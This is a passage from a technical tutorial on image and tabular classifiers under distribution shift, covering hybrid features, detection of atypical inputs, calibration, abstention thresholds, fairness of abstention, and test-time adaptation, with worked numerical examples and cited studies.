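The HPV hybrid was the best classifier at the original hospital, but at the outside hospital it lost most of its advantage over guessing. The organoid hybrid was no better than the fixed features alone on a random split, but had the highest score on new batches. Relying on a random split would therefore have led to the wrong recommendation in both studies, although this is very uncertain because there were few outside patients and batches.

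A hybrid can fail because training sets how much weight each part gets. Suppose the fixed part is right 75% of the time in the training data and the learned part 71%, with independent errors. The more accurate part then decides every disagreement. If the fixed part's accuracy drops to 55% at a new hospital and the learned part's only to 70%, the hybrid is right 55% of the time, because the fixed part still decides every disagreement.

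A designer can reduce this risk by choosing the balance on groups that neither part has trained on:

1. Leave out one hospital, batch or person, and train the two parts separately on the rest.
2. Record both parts' scores for the group left out.
3. Repeat this for every group.
4. Fit the weights of the two scores to all the recorded results.

The weights then reflect how well each part performs on an unfamiliar group. With only six batches, they will still be imprecise, and a simple average of the two scores may work just as well.

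### Tables with the same columns for every model

Banks, schools and hospitals often keep their data in tables with fixed columns, such as age, income and previous diagnoses. Every classifier that uses the same table works from the same description of each case and has the same maximum possible accuracy.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks with natural shifts in the data. No method consistently beat the standard baselines, which included boosted decision trees (many small trees whose answers are added together). Methods meant to improve robustness could narrow the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, but they lowered accuracy on ordinary data. A narrower gap alone is not an improvement, as the half-guessing program in the previous section showed.

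The losses were closely related to changes in how common each label was. A better representation may not prevent such losses. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 60% of people who will fail to repay a loan and 95% of those who will repay. If 10% of applicants fail to repay, its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%. If that share rises to 30%, overall accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

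Sometimes a column disappears, for example because a sensor breaks or a new law forbids its use. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for such changes, found that most models perform poorly when this happens, and that the loss in performance grows roughly in proportion to the importance of the missing columns. The points system for the eight animals, in which laying eggs alone earns enough points for "bird", behaves similarly. If the program fills in 0 for a missing flying or weight column, it still classifies seven of the eight animals correctly. If it fills in 0 for the egg column, no animal reaches the threshold, and it classifies only the four mammals correctly.

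A separate classifier trained without the egg column could get five right, the most possible with the other two columns. A designer who knows which columns may be missing can therefore train backup classifiers in advance, starting with backups for the most important columns.

Designers often add hand-made columns computed from existing ones, such as debt divided by income. This helps a weighted score, which can't divide one column by another. A pretrained tabular model is a network trained on many other tables, so it may already be able to compute such combinations. Results from 2026 suggest that the gains from hand-made columns are shrinking in newer models of this kind. A column with a new measurement, such as milk production for the eight animals, can still help any model.

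### A procedure for choosing

1. Count the independent sources of data as well as the examples. The activity data had 43,511 windows but only 63 people, and the organoid data had 692 images but only six batches. With few sources, start with fixed features or a pretrained network. Training a network from scratch becomes more reasonable as the data cover more people, devices and places. No study above gives a number at which to switch, so test both as the data grow.
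2. Write down what will change in use, such as the users, the scanner or the position of the sensor. Hold out whole groups that differ in the same way, and use them for every comparison. Score atypical members separately.
3. Check how the fixed features respond to each change, either by mathematics, as with the rotated phone, or by measuring their drift. Remove or correct features that drift a lot, unless they carry information that nothing else provides. Then look for pairs of categories that the remaining features cannot separate. If such pairs matter, add a measurement or use learned features from richer input.
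4. Look for a network pretrained on similar data. Try it first with frozen weights and a new last layer, then with careful fine-tuning. Similar data can matter more than a sophisticated design. Rabasco Meneghetti and colleagues got worse results from a network pretrained on three-dimensional CT scans, mostly of the chest and abdomen, than from networks that processed two-dimensional slices.
5. Include a very simple baseline, such as tumour volume and a few clinical facts. Give every candidate the same data, the same access to expert outlines and a similar amount of tuning. If one of them uses extra information, give that information to the others too before crediting the type of feature.
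6. Combine fixed and learned features if they make different mistakes on the groups held out. Keep the hybrid only if it beats the better of its two parts on those groups by more than the variation between groups. Otherwise, use the better part alone. If the two are about equally accurate, fixed features make mistakes easier to trace, while a network may be easier to install on a phone, because nobody has to reprogram 192 formulas for it.

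## Recognising atypical inputs in use

A classifier in use receives inputs without labels, so nobody can see directly which of its answers are wrong. But it can compute a score for each input that helps to predict errors. If the score is bad enough, the classifier can abstain, meaning that it declines to classify the input and passes it to a person or another system.

### Four signals

The cheapest signal is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category, often called its confidence:

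confidence(x) = max_y P(y | x)

A designer can instead measure the distance from the embedding f(x) to the nearest training embeddings, for example by averaging the distances to the five closest or by taking the distance to the hundredth closest.

Mahalanobis distance compares the input with category averages and takes account of how much members normally vary:

D(x) = min_c √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

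Here μ_c is the average embedding of category c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within categories and how they correlate. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation and squares the result. A difference of 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 3 adds 1 to D², while a difference of 1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 25.

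Estimated density, p(x | y), measures how common inputs like x are among members of category y. An input with a low density in every category is unusual. If the designer models each category as a normal distribution with the same Σ, then

−log max_c p(x | c) = ½ D(x)² + constant

so this density and Mahalanobis distance rank all inputs identically. Other density models, such as generative networks, can rank them differently.

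Confidence does not reliably indicate how close an item is to the stored examples. In the earlier example with one stored bird and one stored mammal, an item at a distance of 100 from the nearest animal got the same confidence as an item at a distance of 1.

### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | Atypical member | Intermediate case | Item from no known category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Caught only if the classifier is unsure | Usually caught | Missed if it has a feature that separates the known categories |
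| Distance to nearest examples | Caught if training included few like it | Missed if training included many like it | Caught if its embedding is far from all examples |
| Mahalanobis distance | Often caught, even if training included many like it | Caught only if it is far from both averages | Caught if its embedding is far from all averages |
| Estimated density | Caught if its subtype is rare | Missed if such cases are common | Depends on the density model |

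For example, if the training data include 500 penguins, a new penguin has close neighbours but may still be far from the average bird. Mahalanobis distance would then flag a penguin that the classifier classifies well.

None of the signals catches mislabelled items in use, because a new input has no label yet. But wrong labels in the training data can make the signals unreliable. If a stored bat is labelled "bird", a new bat close to it has a small distance to the stored examples and may be confidently misclassified as a bird.

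Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how often these signals miss items from unknown categories. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. When a dog was compared with an item from a known category, Mahalanobis distance gave the dog the more unusual score only 53.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.537), because the network's training had not required features that separate dogs from cats.

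Confidence failed for a different reason. A low score could mean either an intermediate case or an unknown category. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one defensible label. When Li and colleagues compared these with photographs from unknown categories, confidence-based scores separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unknown ones.

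A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unknown inputs. In another of their examples, a feature has a mean of 0 for known inputs and 2 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A perfect density model rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although most unknown inputs lie on the positive side, and its AUC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places known inputs far below 0 rates every higher value as more unusual, and its AUC is 0.92. The designer would need to know where the unknown inputs lie to choose the less accurate model deliberately.

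A designer can also add an output for "something else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues did this for a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. It recognised bottles and cans as something else but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An extra output is therefore most useful when the designer can predict which other things will appear, such as crabs in photographs from a beach.

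### Atypicality and calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated classifier gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied how calibration varies with two kinds of atypicality:

input atypicality: a(x) = −max_y log p(x | y)

class atypicality: a(y) = −log P(y)

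They estimated the first by fitting normal distributions with a shared Σ to a network's embeddings, and the second from each category's share of the training data. A category with 10% of the examples has a class atypicality of 2.3, and one with 1% has 4.6.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate and worse calibrated for atypical inputs. Accuracy was still lower for atypical inputs when they compared inputs within the same range of confidence. An answer given with 90% confidence is therefore more trustworthy if it concerns an ordinary robin than if it concerns a bird unlike any in the training data. They also prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple logistic model.

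The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithms of all probabilities by a number τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. The designer chooses τ on labelled data kept out of training. One value has to serve every input, but the researchers found that more atypical groups needed larger values. Their method therefore makes the correction depend on atypicality:

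log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) · log P(y | x) + S_y + constant

Here φ is a quadratic function with three adjustable numbers, and S_y is an adjustment for each category. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change which category has the highest probability.

The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Each "fifth" is a fifth of the test images, ranked by input atypicality.

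| Data and group | No correction | Temperature scaling | Correction by atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, most typical fifth | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, most atypical fifth | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, most typical fifth | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, most atypical fifth | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, most typical fifth | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, most atypical fifth | 0.371 | 0.105 | 0.109 |

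The ImageNet results are for ResNet-50 and the others for WideResNet-28. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling improved calibration on atypical images but worsened it on typical ones, and correcting by atypicality avoided this. On CIFAR-100, the atypicality correction did not help. All the test images came from the same source as the images used to fit the correction, so the results do not show how well it would work under distribution shift.

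A classifier can also return several labels instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction chooses these sets of labels so that, for example, 95% of them contain the correct label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that two standard methods reached 95% overall but fell short for atypical inputs. Setting separate thresholds by confidence and atypicality improved the results for those inputs. It reduced the average set size from 21.3 to 15.6 labels for one method, but increased it from 4.2 to 9.1 for the other.

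### Predicting silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence. It cannot be detected from confidence alone, so several researchers have also used information from the embedding.

Shin and Kim argue that ordinary distances mostly repeat what confidence already measures, because a network's embedding varies most in the directions that separate its categories. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

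1. Remove the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most.
2. In what remains, measure the distance to the hundredth nearest training example of the predicted category.
3. Convert this distance and the confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary data.

They tested it on five networks and 77 shifts, including artificial corruptions, drawings and difficult photographs. In the table, AUC is the chance that a wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a right one.

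| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shift, but its average gain was less than 0.01 on each of the three networks in the table. Distances alone did worse than confidence, and on ViT-B/16 they did worse than guessing. CANARY also misses inputs that look typical of the wrong category, such as a bat whose photograph has all the usual features of a bird.

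Confidence also outperformed distance in a smaller test in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026). On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, confidence had an AUC of 0.923, distance to the average of the predicted category had 0.822, and a combination of confidence, distance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) had 0.881. The test used one network, trained once, and a deliberately simple distance measure.

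Distances helped more with CLIP, which gets its probabilities by comparing a photograph with captions. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, fitted a normal distribution to the image embeddings of each category and used

uncertainty = 1 − (highest caption-based probability + s) / 2

where s comes from the density of the image under the predicted category, rescaled so that the values for all categories add up to 1. On five data sets, AUC was 4–23% higher than for the next best method, and as few as ten labelled images per category were enough. CLIP's own confidence makes no use of such images, so it left more room for improvement than the confidence of a network trained on the task. Because s is a ratio, it can still be high for an image far from every category, so this method is better suited to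 finding errors among known categories than to finding unknown ones.

### An abstention example

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. It is right on 97% of the 900 typical inputs and 70% of the 100 atypical ones, which makes it right on 94.3% overall. A person has time to review 100 inputs. Unless stated otherwise, the table assumes that the inputs sent to the person are as difficult as others in their group.

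| Inputs sent to a person | Errors among the rest | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 of 1,000 | 94.3% |
| 100 chosen at random | 51 of 900 | 94.3% |
| 60 atypical and 40 typical | 38 of 900 | 95.8% |
| All 100 atypical | 27 of 900 | 97.0% |
| All 57 errors and 43 others | 0 of 900 | 100% |

A perfect detector of atypical inputs would therefore still miss almost half the errors, and 70 of the 100 inputs it sent for review would already have been classified correctly. A score that predicts errors directly can in principle do better, even if it ignores typicality.

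The benefit also depends on how accurate the reviewer is on atypical inputs. If the reviewer gets 98% of them right, sending them all for review raises the accuracy of the whole process to 97.1%. If the reviewer also finds them hard and gets only 70% right, accuracy stays at 94.3%.

### Choosing a threshold

Reviewing an input is worthwhile if

(P(classifier is wrong) − P(person is wrong)) × cost of an error > cost of a review

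Suppose a review costs 1 unit, an error costs 20, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. The classifier should abstain when its chance of error is above 1/20 + 0.02 = 7%. Its error rate is 30% on atypical inputs and 3% on typical ones, so only the atypical ones are worth reviewing. With no review, the 1,000 inputs cost 1,140 units. Reviewing all the atypical ones reduces this to 680, and using the imperfect score to choose which inputs to review reduces it to 896. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because a classifier that is overconfident about atypical inputs will abstain on too few of them.

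If the goal is a maximum error rate instead, the designer needs two measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Gogulapati chose thresholds as follows:

1. List candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. On labelled calibration images, count the accepted images and the errors among them for each threshold.
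3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for chance and for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the bound below the target.

If there are no errors among m accepted images, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^(1/m), where δ is the allowed chance that the true rate exceeds the bound. With δ = 5%, a designer who tests a single threshold needs 59 accepted images without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Dividing δ by 315 to account for these multiple tests raises the requirement to 171 images.

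Small calibration sets limit what a designer can certify. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images with an observed error rate of 2.05%. With 250 calibration images, a designer could not certify any threshold for distance or for the combination of three signals.

### Unequal abstention between groups

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 inputs come from group A and 200 from group B, and 40 of A's inputs and 60 of B's are atypical. Without abstention, accuracy is 95.7% for A and 88.9% for B. If all the atypical inputs are sent to a person, accuracy on the rest is 97% for both groups, but 5% of A's inputs and 30% of B's have to wait for review. This may help B if the inputs are skin photographs and a specialist looks at them promptly, or harm B if they are loan applications and a review takes three weeks.

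A company could also use abstention to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) includes experiments that made a credit model artificially uncertain about loans above $20,000. An auditor who sees only that the model abstained cannot tell whether the uncertainty is real. The paper suggests checking calibration on data from different periods and subpopulations.

Better calibration can sometimes reduce differences between groups without using group labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied their correction to a classifier of skin conditions and report 69% accuracy for the skin-tone group with the worst result. The best group reached 63% under two versions of temperature scaling, one of which used a separate temperature for each skin tone. Some groups were small, and the paper gives no abstention rates, so a designer still has to measure them.

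### Thresholds after a shift

A threshold can fail when the share of atypical inputs changes, even if the classifier and the score work as well as before on each kind of input. The imperfect score in the example flags 60% of atypical inputs and 4.4% of typical ones. If the share of atypical inputs rises from 10% to 40%, the same threshold sends 267 of 1,000 inputs to the reviewer instead of 100, and accuracy on the rest falls from 95.8% to 91.1%.

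The classifier usually also gets worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite images, with classifiers trained on clear images and their probabilities left uncorrected. Under moderate artificial cloud, their average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all of them became more overconfident. At that accuracy, even if errors were ranked perfectly, sending a person the 10% of inputs ranked most likely to be wrong would leave an accuracy of only 0.34 / 0.9 = 38% on the rest.

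*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that classifiers that can abstain become "over-confidently wrong" as a shift in the data grows. Its tests included tissue images from a new hospital. It recommends combining abstention with a separate check for shifts, such as the fixed-feature monitoring described in the previous section.

Certified thresholds guarantee an error rate only for inputs like the calibration data, so they do not solve the problem of atypical inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested such thresholds on classifiers built from two small language models. With a 5% error target, thresholds certified on ordinary data alone accepted 0% and 1.4% of shifted inputs. With a 10% target, the classifiers accepted more, but the error rate exceeded the target in 4 tests for one model and 6 for the other. Adding artificially shifted calibration data raised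 the first count to 5 and lowered the second to 3.

### Adapting the model to incoming data

Huang and colleagues adjusted CLIP to unlabelled photographs with methods known as test-time adaptation. In their controlled study, the best method depended on the shift. The table compares three of the methods. TPS moves each category's caption embedding slightly, and OnZeta estimates from earlier inputs how common each category is. DeYO, an older method that the researchers tested separately, adjusts the layers that standardise a network's internal values.

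| Method | New photographs and drawings | Specialised categories | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

The specialised categories included car models and flower species. Each method performed best on one kind of shift and about the same as no adaptation on at least one other, so a designer needs to know what kind of shift to expect.

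Adaptation can also ruin a working model. One method in the study normally resets the model after every image. When its updates accumulated instead, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because the model learned from its own errors. A designer who uses adaptation should therefore reset the model regularly and keep an unadapted copy for comparison. Many adaptation methods work by making the model more confident, so a confidence threshold chosen before adaptation may accept too many inputs afterwards.

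### What to log and when to revise

For each input, the system should record the model version, the probabilities, the distance score, the nearest training examples and whether it abstained. It should also record the time and the source, such as the camera or hospital, and the reviewer's answer if there is one. Where the law allows, it should keep the input itself and enough information to compare abstention rates between groups.

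Reviewers also need to check a random sample of accepted inputs, because they would otherwise never see silent failures. With 200 checks a month and a true error rate of 4.2%, the estimated rate is usually within 3 percentage points of the true one. This is enough to notice a rise to 10% but not to 5%. Reviewers should not see the classifier's answer until they have given their own.

| What reviewers find | Likely cause | Revision |
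|---|---|---|
| They agree, and the errors involve one rare subtype | Too few examples | Add examples of that subtype to the training data |
| They disagree with one another | Intermediate cases | Keep all their answers as soft labels, or write a rule for such cases |
| They agree, but similar training examples have another label | Wrong training labels, or features that cannot separate the categories | Check the labels, and if they are right, add a measurement or richer input |
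| They agree that no category fits | A missing category | Add a category or an output for "something else" |
| Errors rise among accepted inputs from one source | A distribution shift | Reset the threshold on new labelled data, then retrain with data from that source |

A single odd case rarely justifies a revision unless the error was dangerous. Ten similar cases in a month are a better reason, and some of them should stay out of training so they can serve as the first examples in a new test.

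The system selects inputs for review because they are unusual, so they are not a representative sample of what the classifier receives. A designer who retrains on them should add randomly chosen inputs or give the unusual ones less weight, so that the classifier does not overestimate how common atypical cases such as penguins are. Retraining also changes the embeddings, so the designer must recompute the category averages, distances and thresholds before putting the new version into use.
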